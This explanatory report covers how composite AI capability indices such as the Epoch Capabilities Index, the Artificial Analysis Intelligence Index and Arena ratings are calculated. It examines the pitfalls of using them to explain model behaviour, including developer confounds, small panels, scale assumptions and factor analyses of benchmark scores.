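# Composite Capability Indices as Explanatory Variables: Developer Confounds, Replication and Choice of Index

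## Composite capability indices and why studies use them to explain model behaviour

A composite capability index is a single number for an AI model's general capability. Its publisher calculates it from the model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests marked in a fixed way, or from many comparisons between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index) from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Researchers also use the Arena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous model answers. Publishers built these indices mainly to compare models, but researchers have since used them to explain why some models behave differently from others.

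In *Is Capability a Liability?*, for example, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked whether more capable language models make worse forecasts of things that grow fast and may then reverse, such as epidemics. Ideally, an experimenter would raise one model's capability and leave everything else about it unchanged, but this isn't possible. Developers raise capability by training larger models, using more or better data, and changing post-training methods, and each of these changes could affect forecasts in its own way. Outside researchers have even less control because they can query Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro but cannot retrain either. Merrill and colleagues therefore looked up each model's ECI and checked whether models with higher values forecast better or worse.

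In a study like this, forecast quality is the outcome to be explained and the ECI is the explanatory variable. The ECI is also an external index, because the researchers took it as given from another body. This saves them a lot of work. The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and few people who want to study measles forecasts would first run 41 benchmarks on every model. The drawback is that they also accept whatever went into the index, including things they would not call capability.

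### Ranking, tracking and explaining

The most familiar use of an index is to rank models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the AA Index in August, it reported that Claude Opus 5 still ranked first, with a score of 63. Someone choosing a model for general work mostly needs the ranking and does not much care how the best model became good. The firm cautions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the index may not apply directly to every use.

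An index can also track progress over time, provided its scale keeps the same meaning from one year to the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind the ECI, estimated that frontier models improved by about 0.6 units a year on the method's original scale, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) lagged the best closed models by 6–7 months on a version of the ECI for cyber capabilities. Across 12,668 academic papers, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found a median gap of 10.45 ECI points between the models tested and the best model available at the time.

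Using a capability index to explain another measurement is more demanding. It matters a great deal why a model has a high score, because anything that tends to accompany a high score might be producing the outcome. *Is Capability a Liability?* is one study that uses an index this way. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses the AA Index to account for differences in how coherent and strong 20 models' preferences are. *Propensity Inference* (2026) plots the ECI against the share of a model's behaviour that strategic considerations account for. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines an outcome that isn't a behaviour, relating capability scores to the demand for different model versions.

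### Why one benchmark or training compute will not do

The score on one good benchmark would be a simpler explanatory variable than a composite index, but a single benchmark separates models only over a narrow range of capability. Ho and colleagues point out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while very good and extremely good models both score 100%. Models now move through the range in between quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% later that year, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index because models had saturated it.

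*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between state-of-the-art models. This is a serious problem for correlation studies. If the ten best models all score between 94% and 96%, their ranking is mostly noise, and those ten may be the models the study is about.

Another problem is that testers have not run every benchmark on every model, and sometimes they no longer can. Merrill and colleagues wanted to add older, weaker models to their study but found that two large hosting services no longer offered Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B or Gemma-2-9B in ready-to-use form. The ECI partly avoids this problem because it can give two models comparable scores even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A single benchmark is also narrow. A mathematics score reflects both a model's mathematical ability and any special effort the developer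 put into that subject. Combining many tests reduces such effects but does not remove them, and Ho and colleagues themselves call it over-simplified to capture capability in a single number.

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, looks like a more objective choice, but one difficulty is that outsiders often do not know it. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose either figure for their most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the topics on which companies are most opaque. Outsiders can estimate compute by other means, but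 the explanatory variable then includes the error in that estimate.

The other difficulty, which full disclosure would not remove, is that developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation across all the models, and the developer for between 14% and 34%, depending on which models they included. They estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the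 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. The same gap was 186-fold on a mathematics benchmark, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

Compute might still serve fairly well as a measure of capability at the frontier, since Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best-scoring models' performance to it. But developers have stopped publishing the compute figures for frontier models.

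Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had earlier found a way to do without compute. They assumed two relations, here for a model m in a family f of related models:

- S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f
- σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

S_m is a short list of capability numbers extracted from ordinary benchmark scores, and C_m is training compute. E_m is the model's error on some new task, and σ⁻¹ converts that error from a 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one. In the first relation, each model family converts compute into capability at its own rate. In the second, capability alone determines performance on the new task. If both hold, a researcher can plot performance against benchmark-derived capability instead of compute, even for a model like GPT-4 whose compute is secret. *Quantifying construct validity in large language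 model evaluations* (2026) notes that this method predicts more accurately than scaling laws based on compute or parameter counts.

The first relation includes the family f, and the second omits it. Omitting f assumes that once we know how capable a model is, knowing its family tells us nothing further about the outcome. This may be close enough to true for a coding benchmark. The assumption is much less safe for how often a model refuses a request or how widely it hedges a forecast, because developers can shape these behaviours on purpose, and in different directions.

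### Developers, hosts, families and releases

Two models might also differ in their developer and host. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, such as OpenAI for GPT-5 or Meta for Llama 3. The host is the company whose servers run the model for users. OpenAI hosts its own models, while Together AI hosts other developers' models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

Models in a model family share a base design, training data or training recipe. Ruan and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-2, which Meta released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A developer lineage is the full series of one developer's models, across several families. OpenAI's lineage, for example, runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo through GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and later models.

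A release group is much smaller and contains near-identical variants or sizes of a single release. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano form one, with ECI scores of 150, 146 and 141 when Merrill and colleagues looked them up. Models in the same group can have different names. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use, so it belongs in the same group as Claude Mythos 5. Some variants are the same model with different settings. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6.1 Terra six times, from "Non-reasoning" to "Max", according to how much the model reasons before it answers.

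A study's panel is the set of models it includes. A panel with all six GPT-6.1 Terra entries would count them as six data points, even though they are closer to one model.

Papers use these terms inconsistently, especially "provider". Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* uses "provider" for a model's host and "model creator" for its developer. Merrill and colleagues have a "Provider" column with entries such as "Meta/Together", which combine developer and host, but in their statistics "provider" means the developer. They also use "lineage" for ten OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards, and "release lineage" for GPT-5 with its mini and nano versions. Their main panel has 28 models, 16 release groups and seven developers, so readers who confuse these units will misjudge how many independent observations the study has.

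### Spearman correlation on five models

Most of these studies report a Spearman correlation (ρ), which measures how closely two rank orders agree, from −1 when one is the reverse of the other to +1 when they are identical. The table below pairs five real ECI scores listed in Merrill and colleagues with invented forecasting scores, where higher is better.

| Model | ECI | Rank by ECI | Forecasting score (invented) | Rank by forecasting | Difference d | d² |
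|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 1 | 41 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 147 | 2 | 58 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 137 | 3 | 55 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | 4 | 70 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 114 | 5 | 62 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

When no two models tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. Here Σd² is 36 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. In this made-up case, the more capable models mostly forecast worse, a pattern called inverse scaling.

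ρ depends only on the order of the scores. If Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 4 instead of 41, ρ would still be −0.8. This suits an index like the ECI, whose scale Epoch AI fixed arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores, so the 15 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o count no more than one point would. Models with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Such ties are common when values are rounded, and five models in the list that Merrill and colleagues used have an ECI of 147.

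A strong ρ from a small panel can easily arise by chance. There are 120 ways to assign five forecasting scores to five models, and 16 of them give a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. Chance would therefore produce a result this strong about 13% of the time.

### The developer as a confound

Chance becomes less of a worry as the panel grows. A confound does not go away like that. A confound is something that affects both the index score and the outcome, and so can create a correlation between them or hide one. In a panel drawn from many companies, the obvious candidate is the developer:

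```
                   developer
       (data, training recipe, post-training)
              /                  \
             v                    v
       index score  --- ? --->  outcome
```

The left arrow stands for everything a developer does that raises scores. Better data or more efficient training can improve real capability, but some gains may come from optimising for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can do this, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI calculation uses only benchmark results and makes no assumptions about the organisation behind a model, so the index does not correct for such differences. The right arrow stands for the developer's direct influence on the outcome. Much of this influence comes from post-training, which follows the initial training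 on text and shapes how a model answers and behaves. For example, one developer may reward cautious forecasts while another rewards confident ones.

Models from different developers also tend to score at different levels on the index. In Merrill and colleagues' list, the three Mistral models have an ECI of 128 or 129, xAI's five models score between 145 and 151, and Anthropic's five score between 143 and 155. Only OpenAI's ten models cover most of the range, from 114 to 150. Comparing low scorers with high scorers in such a panel therefore means, to a considerable extent, comparing Mistral with Anthropic and xAI.

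An invented example shows how badly pooling models from different developers can mislead. Developer A has three models with index scores of 130, 135 and 140 and forecasting scores of 20, 22 and 24. Developer B's models have index scores of 145, 150 and 155 and forecasting scores of 10, 12 and 14. Within each developer, the more capable models forecast better, and ρ is +1. Across all six models, ρ is −0.54 because B makes more capable models but trains them in some way that hurts their forecasts. With other numbers, the difference between developers could cancel a real trend and leave ρ near zero.

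Release date can be a confounder too, because newer models tend to score higher and also differ from older ones as a result of industry-wide training trends.

Most studies therefore begin with a correlation across developers, which researchers can test further in several ways. They can adjust statistically for the developer, which compares each model only with others from the same company, or look for the same pattern within one developer's models. If a developer has released a model's weights, researchers can run a controlled experiment on versions that differ in a known respect, such as size or post-training. They can also repeat the analysis with a different index, in case the result depends on how one publisher measures capability.

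## How the main indices are calculated

The ECI, the AA Index and the Arena rating each give a model a single score, but they use different evidence. Epoch AI calculates the ECI by fitting a statistical model to any benchmark scores it can find. For the AA Index, Artificial Analysis averages the scores from nine tests that it runs itself. Arena calculates its rating from votes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

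The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat exams of different difficulty. Epoch AI treats models as the students and whole benchmarks as the exam questions. Its formula is:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b[C_m − D_b]))

The left side is the expected score of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

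The slope, α_b, determines how quickly the score rises as a model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues relate it to how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small rise in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.368), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.966), or 72%, on ARC-AGI.

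| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(With the rounded slope of 0.21, the ARC-AGI score at 140 is 24%.) ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, measures models near its own level more precisely. Around the midpoint, a chance error of five percentage points changes the implied capability by 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but by less than one on ARC-AGI. For models far from 145, ARC-AGI is the worse test because nearly all of them score close to 0% or 100%.

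Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities. This works because different benchmarks have some models in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model R scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second, so the second is about 10 points harder. Model P was tested only on the first and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above R. Model Q was tested only on the second and scores 50%, which also puts it 10 points above R. P and Q therefore get the same capability estimate, although they have no benchmark in common. The real table is mostly empty. For the original version, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the cells.

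The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI's scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because these two values are arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

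### The Bayesian fit and its intervals

Ho and colleagues estimated every quantity by least squares. They chose the values that minimized the squared gaps between expected and observed scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and allows direct comparisons between models.

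A Bayesian fit starts from priors, which describe how plausible different values are before any data are considered. Epoch AI's priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they favour no particular value. For the slopes, the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes usually vary, so a benchmark with only a few scores is less likely to end up with an extreme slope.

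The fit also needs an assumption about how much observed scores vary around expected ones. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and sets its standard deviation to 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level (a different quantity from the curve σ). If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A gap of a given size between observed and expected scores therefore carries more weight when the expected score is near 100% than when it is near 50%.

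A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first moves scores of 0% up to 0.1% and scores of 100% down to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this adjustment affects the results. It does so because the beta distribution's probabilities depend on the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%. Moving a perfect score to 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes that distance ten times smaller, a change that would have had little effect under least squares.

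A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but all its scores then count, including those near 0 or 1. Its published ECI is the average of the plausible values, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values by definition. All other intervals describe a model's position relative to these two, which matters more the further a model is from them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any error in the estimated distance between the anchors also stretches or shrinks the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.

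Intervals can be wide compared with the score differences that decide a ranking. Before the switch, Epoch AI listed o3 at 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain. The Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values, so one can count how often o3 scores higher. A study that uses only the published averages in a correlation ignores this uncertainty.

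### Domain-specific ECIs

Epoch AI publishes separate ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A researcher who studies coding agents may want the software engineering ECI rather than the general one. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general ECI and re-estimates each model's capability by least squares, using only its scores on that domain's benchmarks. A model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of those benchmarks.

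With a single benchmark and no penalty term, the calculation would amount to solving the ECI formula for capability:

C_m = D_b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b

where s is the observed score. A model that scores 73% on a mathematics benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1 would get 150 + 10 = 160. If its general ECI is 155, it does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere.

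These indices cannot show whether mathematics has progressed faster than other fields. Suppose all models had improved twice as fast in mathematics. The general fit has only one capability number per model, so it would account for the rapidly rising scores by giving the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes. The domain calculation would then reuse those slopes, so the extra progress would not appear in the domain indices. Comparisons between models are safer, because one developer's models can still stand out in mathematics.

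The general ECI draws on almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI adds 34 of them and fits all the benchmarks together before estimating the domain values. The mathematics and software indices contain no new data, so if a correlation holds for both the general ECI and the Math ECI, the second result only weakly confirms the first.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

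The AA Index is a plain weighted average. Version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, has four categories that count for 25% each.

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects with many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
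| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

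If a model gains 10 percentage points on FrontierCode, its index rises by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5. These increases are the same whether the model went from 45% to 55% or from 85% to 95%. Under the ECI formula, the second improvement would be three times as large as the first.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its main result is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis calculates the rating from a checklist and comparisons between pairs of models. It then converts the rating to a score with (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the score to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, so it scores 25%. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index.

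Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash judge these pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce bias towards a judge's own family of models. Any remaining bias would favour Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over developers with no judge on the panel. A model's developer would then affect its index score for reasons unrelated to capability.

One organisation runs every test, so all models get the same prompts and marking criteria, and no score comes from a developer's own announcement. Some settings still differ. Models that reason before answering may write as much as their developer allows, while others must stop at 16,384 tokens. The organisation also follows a developer's advice on temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Many of the test answers are hard to train on. According to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private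 Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026), private test sets and evaluations with held-out answers make up 60% of version 5.

Some of the tests measure conduct as well as skill. AA-Omniscience gives credit for a low hallucination rate, and AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a guardrail. If a study used an index containing these tests to explain either behaviour, the explanatory variable would already include part of the outcome.

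### Arena ratings

A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes of Arena's users into ratings. It gives each model i a positive strength s_i and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two votes out of three. Leaderboards usually put strengths on the Elo scale, with R_i = 400 log₁₀(s_i) plus a constant. The formula then becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

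A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models can be rated against each other without a direct comparison, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time.

The Arena rating formula is close to the ECI formula, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that Elo and the simplest form of item response theory have the same equation apart from units. The ECI differs by giving each benchmark its own slope. The larger difference is that Arena ratings are based on votes for the answer somebody preferred, and people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout as well as its correctness. Developers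 can shape tone and layout in post-training, so an Arena rating is a risky explanatory variable for outcomes that depend on how a model answers.

### First principal components

Researchers also built their own capability scores in two 2024 papers, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that vary most across a set of models. In the first sum, which varies the most, a benchmark gets a large weight if its scores rise and fall with those of many others. Ruan and colleagues kept a few of these sums as the "short list of capability numbers" in their scaling laws. Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, used only the first sum and correlated it with models' scores on safety benchmarks.

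The weights here depend on which models are in the panel. Adding ten small models or dropping one developer can shift the first component, which changes every model's score.

### Missing data, weights and revisions

| | ECI | AA Index | Arena rating | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Works with gaps if four scores are in range | Needs all nine tests | Needs votes, but not for every pair | Needs a full table or estimates for the gaps |
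| Source of the weights | The fit, plus Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks | Artificial Analysis | Users' prompts and votes | The models and benchmarks in the table |
| Developer-reported scores | Some | None | None | Depends on the study |
| Revision of past values | Whenever Epoch AI refits | With new versions | As votes come in | Whenever the table changes |

The ECI can be calculated when some scores are missing, but the fit treats a missing score as if it carried no information, even though developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI takes some scores, mostly on older benchmarks, from developers' own reports and acknowledges that these might be cherry-picked. To limit the effect, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

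To check for inflation, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities once from benchmarks on which leading developers publish results and once from benchmarks on which they don't. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher on the original scale, on which the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so this difference is not good evidence of inflation. But it is an average over all models, and one developer could still gain much more than another.

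The ECI's weights come from a statistical fit, but they also depend on human choices about which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the answers stayed the same. If Epoch AI collects many mathematics benchmarks, mathematics will count for more. Readers can at least see the AA Index's weights in a table and disagree with them.

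Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the AA Index for 2026 alone, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. Version 5.0 dropped four tests that had made up 35% of version 4.3, replacing one of them with HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5's score of 63 in August is therefore not comparable with a 63 today. ECI values also change, but less noticeably. They may shift slightly when new results arrive, even for models with no new data of their own, and the November switch replaced the whole fitting method. A study should state the AA version it used, or the date it copied its ECI values, because a revision can change the order of models as well as their scores.

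### Does the scale have real intervals?

On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 80 to 90. Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes a similar claim for the ECI, describing the scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The organisation relies on this when it reports trends. It found that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Comparing these rates only makes sense if a point represents the same improvement at different levels of the scale.

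*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, starting with the curve σ, which converts scores into distances. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark. On the logistic curve, the steps from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% are about equal. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the first step would be almost four times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%.

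With many overlapping benchmarks, the fit determines the distances between models, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

Another objection is that benchmarks change along with the models. Since 2024, new benchmarks have concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Part of the acceleration in 2024 might therefore come from tests better matched to the models rather than from faster progress, though according to the essay the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

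The first objection does not apply to Arena ratings, because strengths in a Bradley-Terry model correspond to definite odds of winning. But the ratings measure only winning, and beating another model at coding 1,000 times out of 1,001 does not make a model a thousand times better at coding. The case for equal intervals is weakest for the AA Index, because it adds up percentage points from tests of very different difficulty.

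Measures with natural units do not solve the problem. The evaluation group METR uses the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. In minutes, that increase was larger than all progress up to Claude Opus 4.5. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which would make the same increase a gain of six or seven points on the ECI.

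Pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, has a natural unit too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures after OpenAI had released its own, and noted that labs rarely share such data. Loss also doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later. The essay compares loss to human reaction time, which can be measured exactly but is only loosely related to intelligence.

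Epoch AI's claim holds within its own formula, because a ten-point increase always raises the log-odds of the expected score on a given benchmark by the same amount. The data do not show that equal point increases are equal gains in capability in any wider sense. This may not matter much for a broad picture, since the essay reports a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and their ranks, and accepts that another curve would mostly change the finer spacing.

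For studies that use an index as an explanatory variable, the consequences depend on the statistic. A Spearman correlation survives any rescaling that preserves the order of the models. Regression slopes do not. Interactions, where the slope differs between groups of models, are especially fragile, as this invented example shows:

| Model | Developer | Index | Index after stretching the top | Outcome |
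|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 120 | 100 | 10 |
| A2 | A | 130 | 104 | 12 |
| B1 | B | 140 | 112 | 16 |
| B2 | B | 150 | 128 | 24 |

On the first index, the outcome rises by 0.2 per point for developer A and by 0.8 for developer B. A researcher might conclude that capability matters four times as much in B's models. On the stretched index, both slopes are 0.5. The order of the models is the same on both indices, and ρ is +1 on both.

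An ordinary regression with developer fixed effects has the same weakness, because its estimates depend on the distances between models from the same developer. If the outcome rises steadily with the index among one developer's models and falls steadily among another's, that difference in direction is a more robust finding, because no order-preserving change of scale can remove it.

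## Factor analyses of benchmark scores and the profiles of developers

The ECI and the AA Index each summarize a model's capabilities in one number. This loses little information if a model that is good at one kind of task is usually about as good at the others, but a lot if each company's models have their own strengths. Researchers have tested how much is lost by finding how few dimensions can account for a table of benchmark scores.

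### Epoch AI's two components

After the first component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, principal component analysis looks for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and continues in this way. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

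With 12 benchmarks and an r of 0.79, the first component's share of the variance is 81%. A large first component therefore shows that the benchmarks correlate strongly, but does not explain why.

Random numbers also produce components of unequal size. To allow for this, researchers often run a parallel analysis. They generate many random tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, and keep only the real table's components that are larger than about 95% of their random counterparts.

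Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from November 2025, applied both methods to the scores behind the ECI. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the best ones. It then converted the scores to log-odds and filled each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores.

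The first component explained about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest ranged only from 0.19 (FrontierMath Tier 4) to 0.30 (GPQA Diamond), so it was close to a plain average. The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. Models score higher on the second component if they do well on The Agent Company (weight 0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which test office and computer tasks. They score lower if they do well on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), or on FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26).

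The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest values were all OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models split this way even though the calculation used no information about developers. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Filling in missing scores may have exaggerated the split. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores are estimated mostly from theirs, which makes the family look more uniform than it would in real test results.

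*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found a related pattern in a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. Four of the top five models on the second component were Claude models, and competition mathematics was again at the opposite end. But agentic web search was at that end too, while coding and long-context tests were at the Claude end, so "good at agentic tasks" is too broad a description. The bottom five models came from four companies and included tiny models such as Llama 3.2 1B, so this was not a Claude–GPT divide. The two analyses are not fully independent, because some of the scores in the larger table came from Epoch AI.

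The Claude pattern also appears in the domain-specific ECIs. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better in software engineering and worse in mathematics than their general ECI would suggest. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI, so that weakness may be disappearing.

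### Correlations and release dates

Epoch AI also correlated benchmarks pair by pair and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. The small difference suggests that scores depend more on what the categories have in common than on what separates them.

These figures come with the caveat that a wide range of release dates inflates them. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

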